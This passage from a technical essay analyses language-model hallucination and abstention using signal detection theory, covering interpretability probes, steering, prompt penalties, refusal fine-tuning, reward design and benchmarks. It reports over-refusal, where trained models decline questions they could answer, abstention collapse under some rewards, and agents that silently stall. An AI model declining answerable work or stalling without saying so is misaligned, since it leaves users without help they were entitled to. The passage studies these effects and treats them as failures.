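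The result is only a weak counterexample to the claim that models need a self-model. A model that searches a whole book and finds nothing should account for how often it misses things in texts of that length. If it finds 70% of the numbers that are present, and 80% of the questions have an answer, there is still a 55% chance that a number it failed to find is in the book. A confident reply of "none" would then overestimate how well it had searched. But the prompt didn't offer "I couldn't find it" as a reply, and a model that has not found the number gains nothing by guessing one.

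The models also made the opposite error. In one version of the task, the book contained numbers for four other words but none for the word in the question. Models often gave one of those four numbers, and some made up an answer from the story itself. In a German text that did contain the right number, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1600, the altitude in metres at which one of the characters lives.

Comparing two of ONERULER's tasks could separate sensitivity from the criterion. In one, the text contains four irrelevant numbers, and in the other it contains three irrelevant numbers and the right one. The share of "none" replies would give the correct-rejection rate in the first task and the miss rate in the second, for texts that are otherwise alike. Kim and colleagues report only accuracy, which also counts wrong numbers as errors, and they leave out refusals and replies that ran out of space. Their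 results show that both misses and false alarms occur and that the wording of the prompt strongly affects the misses, but not whether a model that answers "none" too often is also worse at telling the two kinds of text apart.

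## Studies of the internal signals behind answering and abstaining

An invented biography of Edvin Tarrow does not show whether anything inside the model marked the name as unfamiliar. Researchers have therefore searched models' internal activity for a signal that roughly corresponds to having no information about a subject, and have strengthened or weakened it to see whether the answers change.

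### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model holds a list of numbers for each token of a text, about two thousand in a small model, and every layer adds to the values in that list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these lists to predict some property, such as whether the model's answer will be wrong. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If a probe succeeds, the lists contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

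A sparse autoencoder finds patterns without labels. It learns to rebuild each list x from a large dictionary of fixed directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and each a is the strength of one direction. Training penalizes both the error in rebuilding x and the number of nonzero strengths, so each x is rebuilt from only a few directions. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or the opening of an apology.

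Steering, which Dong and colleagues used to shift models' criteria, adds a multiple of a direction to the list while the model is running:

x_new = x + αd

Large pushes can disrupt a model whatever their direction, so a good experiment also tries random ones.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used these tools on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other.

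Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. The most general features were in the middle layers. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called "20 Angry Men" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and preventing the model from writing along the "unknown" direction reduced them greatly. Steering could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player or invent facts about a non-existent one called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was about twice the size of the model's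 ordinary activity, so the results may exaggerate the role these features normally play.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, yet those features changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused a mechanism that next-token training had already produced. This is evidence against the claim in premise 3 that next-token training gives a model little knowledge of its own gaps.

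Most of the "unknown" entities were real, because they came from Wikidata. The features therefore indicate that the model lacks stored facts about an entity, not that the entity doesn't exist. That would still be enough for a model to decline a question about Tarrow.

### "Can't answer" as the default

A feature for unknown names seems to conflict with premise 1, since an unknown name supplies no evidence of its own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a way such a feature could arise. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute, with 30 million features, for part of the network and used it to trace which features led to a given output. They then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

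When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku output an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball". In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features led to the apology. Features active in any conversation with the assistant switch this group on, so it appears to be on by default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens it and also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

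Michael Jordan's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Strengthening the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin made it name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them during the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

This resembles how people infer absence. Nothing in the prompt indicates that Batkin is unknown, and Haiku declines because nothing has switched off the default, much as Mazor's shopper rules out a durian because there is no smell. This default also explains how a network can have a feature for unknown names. The feature is active for any name unless recognition suppresses it, like the features Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2 that stay active unless a certain word appears.

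The method fails when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Haiku declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name is less familiar.

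Suppose the "can't answer" activity starts at 10 and the model answers if it falls below 5. Jordan's name lowers it by 9, Batkin's by nothing and Karpathy's by 6. The activity falls to 4 for Karpathy, so the model answers, although the drop comes from his familiar name and not from a stored title. In signal detection terms, this is a noise trial with strong evidence, because the signal is a stored fact but the evidence is the familiarity of the name. A stricter criterion would prevent the error, but the model would also decline questions it can answer about moderately well-known people.

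The Karpathy case seems to count against premise 2. An observer with a good self-model would recognize that it can know a researcher's field without remembering the titles of his papers, but Haiku appears to rely mostly on how familiar the name is.

The evidence comes from only a handful of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Still, the evidence suggests that this assistant abstains by default, which is the opposite of premise 4.

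### A small model that answers by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, a post-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters. The test had 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and the rest about events after the training text ended.

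| Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure facts | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Recent events | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen gave a wrong answer to two thirds of the obscure questions and never declined one. It declined only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Its refusals almost always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It seems to decline because it detects a late date in the prompt, not because it lacks the fact.

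Kazei also searched 32,768 features for ones that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. One feature was active in every refusal and promoted the opening word "As". The search found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and Kazei concludes that they come from Qwen's ordinary attempt to answer when it lacks the fact. The search could have missed such a feature, because the autoencoder came from the base version of the model and captured only half of the variation in these lists. Qwen never refused an obscure question, which is stronger evidence that it answers by default.

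Steering changed how replies began more than how they ended. A push slightly smaller than Qwen's ordinary activity made 97% of 30 wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% became refusals, and the others still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the refusal's opening words, without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of right answers stayed right. The direction seems to affect whether Qwen begins to decline, and seems to have little to do with whether it has the fact.

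Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Claude. But a classifier given only the wording of these questions predicted Llama's refusals almost as well as one given its internal activity, so Llama may also have been reacting to dates. PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, gives better evidence. Llama declined 63% of those questions and Qwen declined 2%. A probe on Llama's internal activity predicted Llama's refusals 18 percentage points more accurately than a classifier using only the wording.

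### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten post-trained models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with ones that had no known answer or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Just before each model's first word, they measured

Δ = (highest score of any token that could begin an answer) − (highest score of any token that could begin an abstention)

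A model commits to an answer if Δ is zero or more. The sign of Δ matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. On average across models and tests, Δ was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models contain evidence about which questions they can answer.

To find where Δ comes from, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, with added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They called components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed shut under pressure to open. These components made up about 5% of the total in a typical model.

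The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. By 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, every model had more than twice as many of them as abstention-promoting ones, and the numbers evened out only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate because commitment builds up early and the later correction is often too weak.

The paper's experiments suggest that the commitment-promoting components account for much of the models' sensitivity, while the abstention-promoting components mainly shift the criterion. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made models answer questions they had previously declined, the opposite of what the name implies. It also made Δ worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, reducing the area under the ROC curve by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when random components were removed. Removing the abstention-promoting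 components reduced it by only 0.03.

The researchers also strengthened each group up to threefold. The table gives average rates and the d′ and c calculated from them, with answerable questions as the signal trials.

| Change | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 29.6% | 1.00 | +0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting components stronger | 79.0% | 41.8% | 1.01 | −0.30 |
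| Abstention-promoting components stronger | 58.5% | 19.7% | 1.07 | +0.32 |

Both changes moved the criterion and left sensitivity almost the same. Without either change, the average criterion was close to neutral, and the models wrongly declined about as many questions as they wrongly answered. This is hard to reconcile with premise 4, at least for post-trained models on questions like these. It also makes it questionable to call the correction "too weak", because with a d′ of 1, a stronger correction would make the models decline many more answerable questions.

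Weak sensitivity at the output seems to be the larger problem. A small classifier trained on the separate contributions of the models' components to Δ made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. It cut wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the original figures imply, the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, and d′ rose to about 1.8. As in Laubrock's study of AI-written texts, the internal activity contained information that was not fully reflected in the models' answers.

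### Could post-training explain the difference?

The findings on Haiku and on the ten models can both be right. Lindsey and colleagues traced what activates certain features in a few conversations, while Nguyen and colleagues added up what each component contributes to the first word. A "can't answer" feature could be active from the start and still influence the output late.

Post-training is the most likely reason that Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B differ. Haiku itself guessed when continuing a sentence and declined when acting as the assistant. The developers of Llama 3 looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. Kazei finds no such stage in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from the Gemma 2 report about including training examples that encourage refusals, which makes the contrast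 with Gemma less sharp.

Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model's answers on PopQA would be right and compared them with predictions from the wording of the question. The probe was better by about 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. Model size is a poor explanation for this difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model.

But Llama and Qwen also differ in their training text and design. None of these studies isolated the cause, which would require post-training two copies of the same base model, only one of them with examples of declining questions it can't answer. If post-training is the cause, next-token training supplies the familiarity signal and later training connects it to abstention. Premise 3 would then be right that next-token training gives a model little reason to admit its gaps, but wrong that it leaves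 the model with little information about them.

### How well probes detect invented content

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by using web search to check each item in about 25,000 texts. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for Llama-3.3-70B, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy is an output-based method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The adapters are small trainable additions to the model.

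| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were trained only on invented items but also did well on mathematics, so they seem to have learned something more general about errors. They worked nearly as well on text written by other models, with scores usually falling by only 0.02 to 0.04. This makes them less likely to be detecting a model's awareness of its own guessing. They may instead detect that a statement fits poorly with what the monitoring model has stored.

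These scores are still too low for routine use. With a threshold that flags 10% of genuine items, the best probe catches 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If 100 of 1,000 items are invented, it will flag 72 of those and 90 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model and make it abstain, but meaningfully reducing false answers meant losing about half of the right ones. The labels are also imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

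A probe's high score can also come from the question rather than the model's state. A probe may learn that questions about obscure films usually get wrong answers, and a classifier given only the question could learn this too. On Kazei's test, the probe that predicted Qwen3-1.7B's right answers beat such a classifier by at most 3 percentage points. Few probe studies include this comparison.

Simpler measures sometimes predict errors better than probes do. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. In the five largest, the probability that the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than a probe did. For Pythia-6.9B, the results table gives an area under the curve of 0.76 for this probability and 0.66 for the probe, although the text reports a larger gap of 0.157. A probe,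 however, can work before the model has written anything. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on far more data, but for Llama-3.1-8B a linear probe was still slightly worse than an output-based measure on short trivia answers. Their probes had the clearest advantage on long texts.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

Roy and colleagues also steered each of the seven models along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. None of the six strengths they tried corrected any wrong answers. This is surprising, since a disturbance should occasionally correct an answer that the model nearly got right. In Kazei's steering experiments, up to 10% of wrong answers became right. Roy and colleagues changed only one layer at one position, so other interventions might have worked.

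If the models lacked the facts, we would expect a low correction rate. One direction can't contain a different answer to each of thousands of questions, though it can carry a warning that applies to all of them. Abstaining would have been a reasonable response to that warning, but the experiment counted only right answers as corrections. Also, six of the seven models were base models, which have had no special training to abstain.

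*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) examines inventions that are hard to detect from a model's output. Chauhan gave Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 500 unanswerable questions, and between 88% and 93% of the replies were confident inventions. He then tried to detect them with three kinds of output-based measure: agreement between repeated answers, the probability of the answer's tokens, and the verdict of a judge model. None did much better than chance, and for GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 measures did worse. The first two kinds cannot detect an invention that a model repeats confidently, and a judge model may lack the same knowledge as the model it is judging.

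A probe on Llama-3-8B's final layer also failed on the unanswerable questions, where its area under the curve was 0.44, compared with 0.72 on ordinary trivia. Probes on two earlier layers reached 0.63 and 0.61, but only the 0.63 result remained distinguishable from chance after Chauhan corrected for testing four layers. Some signal may therefore exist in the middle of the network even when the final layer shows none.

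The test is weaker evidence against output-based measures than it appears. Every question was unanswerable, so the measures had to distinguish invented answers from the few replies that admitted the question couldn't be answered. Such an admission can also consist of very probable tokens, as Kazei observed in Qwen's refusals. The probe's result is uncertain too, because only 36 of Llama's replies counted as correct. A test with both answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether confidence helps tell them apart.

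### Wrong answers when the model has the right one

The strongest counterexamples to the view that hallucinations come from missing information are errors about facts the model has. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) defines a confident error of this kind as one in which the model has the knowledge to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer to the prompt at hand, with certainty in that answer above a set threshold.

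In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then used other prompts with the same meaning to bring out errors. To check this classification, they steered the models, which reduced errors by up to 22% for facts counted as known and by less than 8% for the rest. Confident errors made up 9% to 43% of cases and occurred in both base and post-trained models.

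*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that rewording can fix from errors that persist under every wording. If rewording fixes an error, the model had access to the fact all along. Teaching it to notice when information is absent would then at best replace a wrong answer with an unnecessary "I don't know".

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this is in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added up the probability of every first token that could begin the right answer. In post-trained models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers had a total of at least 20%, and this share was higher in larger models.

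In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave about 50% probability to possible openings of that answer. This was split among "Saint", "St" and "C", so the model chose a token that begins "Moscow", which had 31%. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings before choosing would have put the right answer first. In large post-trained models, the split mostly disappears, and the wrong token has a higher probability than the right one. The average probability of the wrong token in such cases rose from 31% in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 57% in the largest, while in base models it stayed near 30% at every size. Post-training seems to make models look more confident in these errors.

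The range of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the models had the answer. In about four fifths of these cases, the model chose a first token that fits the right answer and went wrong afterwards, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had the answer "Adam Smith". If we count only the cases where the first token was already wrong, the share falls to between 3% and 10%. The 20% threshold is also generous, because Yeom and colleagues found these totals to be well calibrated, which means that an answer with a total of 20% is right only about one time in five.

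Scoring could inflate the figures further. The study counted a reply as wrong if it contained none of the listed forms of the answer, and automatic scorers can reject many correct replies, as Cacioli's first scorer did. A correct reply in an unlisted form would look like an error made despite knowledge, and larger models would produce more such replies.

Even with these reservations, errors of this kind seem to matter more as models improve. On 3,000 questions, the smallest post-trained Llama model gave 2,158 wrong answers where the right answer had a total below 20%, while the 70-billion-parameter model gave 879. Wrong answers where the right answer had a higher total rose from 401 to 780. A better signal for missing knowledge would mainly help with the errors below 20%, which are becoming less common.

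## Experiments that change how readily a model answers

If hallucination is mainly a criterion problem, making a model stricter about when it answers should remove many wrong answers and few right ones. If a model hardly distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, strictness will remove almost as large a share of its right answers as of its wrong ones, and only improving its knowledge or its ability to make that distinction will help. Experiments that change the prompt or the training can measure this loss of right answers.

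A question counts here as a signal trial if the model gets it right when it has to answer, and as a noise trial if it gets it wrong. A model that answers everything could halve its wrong answers by abstaining where its evidence is weakest. It would lose fewer than 1% of its right answers with a d′ of 2.5, 16% with a d′ of 1, 31% with a d′ of 0.5, and half with a d′ of 0.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

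The easiest intervention is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested this on 11 leading models of the time, using school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. Every prompt allowed the reply "I don't know". Some prompts also set a score of one point for a right answer and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. At the 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% sure.

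*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that penalties for wrong answers have only partly changed when models abstain. In one study it reviews, leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but they did not follow the best policy. They chose better when the researchers separated answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to abstain. In another study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored below a program that always abstains.

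*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer between half a point and two points. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. But the prompt also offered four points for a right answer, so the break-even confidence rose only from 11% to 33%. If a model was fairly sure of its choice, answering gave the higher expected score at either penalty.

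Moon ran an experiment to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering abstention as a reply. It used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of post-training. The prompts stated the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with a threshold between 50% and 99%. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of 500 trivia questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%.

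With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often. On an average of 13.5% of questions, the models abstained at a low threshold but answered at a higher one, which a model following the rule would never do. One model did this on 40% of questions. When a sentence permitted abstaining but gave no threshold, the models abstained 55% of the time.

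Moon also used a program to apply the threshold outside the model. The program asked the model, in a new chat, whether its answer was right, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The models got about 47% of the questions right when they had to answer, so d′ and c can be estimated from the averages. The last column gives the best criterion for a d′ of 1.1.

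| Method | Threshold | Answered | Right, among questions answered | d′ | c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I abstain" line | 50% | 7% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| "I abstain" line | 75% | 9% | 84% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| "I abstain" line | 90% | 8% | 81% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Outside program | 50% | 46% | 71% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outside program | 75% | 17% | 82% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Outside program | 90% | 4% | 89% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

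The "I abstain" line moved the criterion to about 1.5, which would suit a threshold of roughly 80%, and the criterion stayed there regardless of the threshold in the prompt. The outside program put the criterion close to the ideal value each time. Neither method had much sensitivity, and when both answered the same number of questions, Moon found no clear difference in which questions they selected.

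The program did well partly because Moon had calibrated it on the same set of questions. After calibration on TriviaQA, it was too lenient on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, and at a threshold of 75% it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. An estimate of one's own reliability is only useful if it fits the questions being asked.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain why the models ignored the threshold. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice without a question or an answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, were much better at using a stated probability,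 yet a higher threshold hardly changed how often they abstained on trivia.

### Training a model to decline

Refusal-aware fine-tuning uses examples to teach a model to abstain. Developers ask the model a large set of questions, keep its right answers, replace the wrong ones with "I don't know", and train the model on the result. R-Tuning is a well-known version. The method often causes over-refusal, in which the model also declines questions it used to answer correctly.

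Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, tried to reduce over-refusal by choosing which "I don't know" examples to train on. For each one, they computed the gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters. They kept the examples whose gradients best matched the average for unknown questions. They also gave more weight to examples that would affect unknown questions more than known ones.

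The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three sets of questions: MMLU (multiple choice), TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The "prompt only" rows come from the untrained model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know. The estimates of d′ and c assume that the hit rate is the share of right answers the model still gave, and that the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers it still gave.

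| Questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | – | – |
| MMLU | Prompt only | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| MMLU | GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| TriviaQA | Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | – | – |
| TriviaQA | Prompt only | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| TriviaQA | GRAIT | 55.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% | 0.8 | −0.5 |
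| Natural Questions | Original model | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | – | – |
| Natural Questions | Prompt only | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Natural Questions | GRAIT | 21.9% | 38.8% | 39.3% | −0.3 | −0.2 |

On MMLU, the model trained with GRAIT gave about as many right answers as the prompted model and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Changing the criterion alone could not do that, so the training must have improved how well the model's abstentions matched the gaps in its knowledge. The trained model still lost a quarter of the original model's right answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. They found that examples that pushed the model to decline unknown questions tended to push it to decline known ones too, with a correlation of 0.89.

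GRAIT's advantage over R-Tuning comes mostly from a stricter criterion, much like CAST's reduction of false alarms in vision models. After R-Tuning, Llama answered 63.9% of MMLU questions correctly and 21.6% incorrectly, which gives a d′ of 1.3 and a c of about −1.1. If that model's criterion moved to GRAIT's position with no change in sensitivity, it would answer about 48% correctly and 8% incorrectly. GRAIT's actual figures are only slightly better.

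The choice of known examples also mattered. GRAIT keeps the questions that the model answers most reliably. When Zhu and colleagues instead used those it answers least reliably, d′ on MMLU fell from 1.5 to 1.0. They suspect that barely known questions are hard for the model to distinguish from unknown ones, so training it to answer one kind and refuse the other teaches it little.

The negative d′ on Natural Questions, which weren't part of the training, is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning itself seems to have damaged Llama's answers. A control model trained without any "I don't know" examples also fell to 21.0% right on these questions. Taken literally, the negative value means that the model abstained more on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't. The same problem affects the estimate for TriviaQA, which rises from 0.8 to 1.5 if the control replaces the original model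 as the baseline. On ARC, which was also unfamiliar but has multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU, GRAIT's d′ was 1.3, compared with 0.2 for the prompt.

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B the threshold rule, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. With either kind of training, when told "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, where it had previously answered few or none.

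It's also unclear whether such training gives a model knowledge of itself. OLMo was no better at choosing which questions to answer after learning from its own record than after learning from another model's. Moon therefore describes what OLMo learned as a sense of which questions are difficult in general. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, though, the model's own record helped a little. The mirror effect that premise 2 predicts could also come from general difficulty, since a model usually misses the facts that most models miss.

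### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can shift the criterion directly, because developers choose the reward for each outcome. With a binary reward, abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer. A ternary reward gives abstaining a middle value, for example 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

The choice between a binary and a ternary reward matters because GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes two answers, "I don't know" and an invention. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that a binary reward scores both −1, so neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from the pair. A ternary reward scores the abstention higher, so training makes it more probable. In the paper's experiments, the binary reward quickly drove abstention to almost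 zero, while the ternary reward preserved it.

*KARL* (2026) found the same suppression of abstention. Binary rewards eliminated it and left a high rate of hallucination, although they made models more accurate, including on new tasks. Because a well-defined change in reward produced the default of answering described in premise 4, this result supports the incentive account of Kalai and colleagues more directly than their survey of benchmarks does.

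A fixed ternary reward can also fail in the opposite way, by making the model abstain too often. GRPO usually divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention is then about 2.6 standard deviations above average, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 100. Early in training, when many groups contain no right answer, this strongly pushes the model to abstain regardless of the penalty. *KARL* describes how this can end in collapse, because once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

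In groups that also contain right answers, the size of the reward does matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. One would expect this if larger models had a higher d′.

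*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining according to how much the model's answers to a question agree, a rough measure of confidence. The method preserved accuracy and achieved the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but it beat the fixed ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

All of these rewards fix one criterion for every user. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead puts a threshold τ in the prompt and uses it in the reward. A right answer gains 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. At τ = 0.85, a wrong answer loses almost six times what a right one gains. According to Moon's review, one earlier attempt at this left models insensitive to the stated threshold and another produced a weak response, although separate models, each trained with one penalty, worked well.

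### Reasoning training and search

Developers train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers. If binary rewards suppress abstention, this training should too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

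Those models are now more than a year old. A drop in abstention alone could come from a looser criterion or from weaker sensitivity, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests a looser criterion. It found that reasoning models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but did not abstain accordingly. Moon found a similar pattern in another stage of post-training, in which models learn from people's or other models' preferences between answers. This stage made the models 9 percentage points more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with almost no change in accuracy or in how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

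Later tests of agents show that some models hold back without saying so. In *AgentAbstain*, the agent silently took no critical action in 17.8% of the runs in which it should have abstained. The benchmark counts this as a failure because a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on. Counting it as a success would raise Kimi K2.5's main score, which requires a model both to act when appropriate and to abstain when necessary, by 24 points. Even then, the best of the 17 models would reach only 75%.

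Search adds to the knowledge a model can use. Some noise trials become signal trials because the model can find facts it never stored, and it can also check names against the search results. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label invented items using web search. It caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items, for a d′ of about 1.9.

An empty search result is still a lack of evidence. In the earlier high-threshold example, an unrecognized name was probably real if the language model recognized 80% of real people, but probably not if it recognized 95%. Search could raise a model's recognition rate from 80% to 95%. The model should then decline to write about Edvin Tarrow, but only if it knows that its search is that thorough. A model that treats every empty result as proof that a person never existed would be wrong about the real people its search misses,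 such as some users' grandparents.

### The models of autumn 2026

Public tests of models now count wrong answers and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

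Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, is about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, on their medium and high settings, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Gemini's caution came with fewer correct answers. Neither Gemini setting has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, each must therefore have answered no more than about 66% of the questions correctly, at least 13 points below Fable 5.2. Gemini may have lacked the knowledge to answer some of the additional questions and declined others it could have answered.

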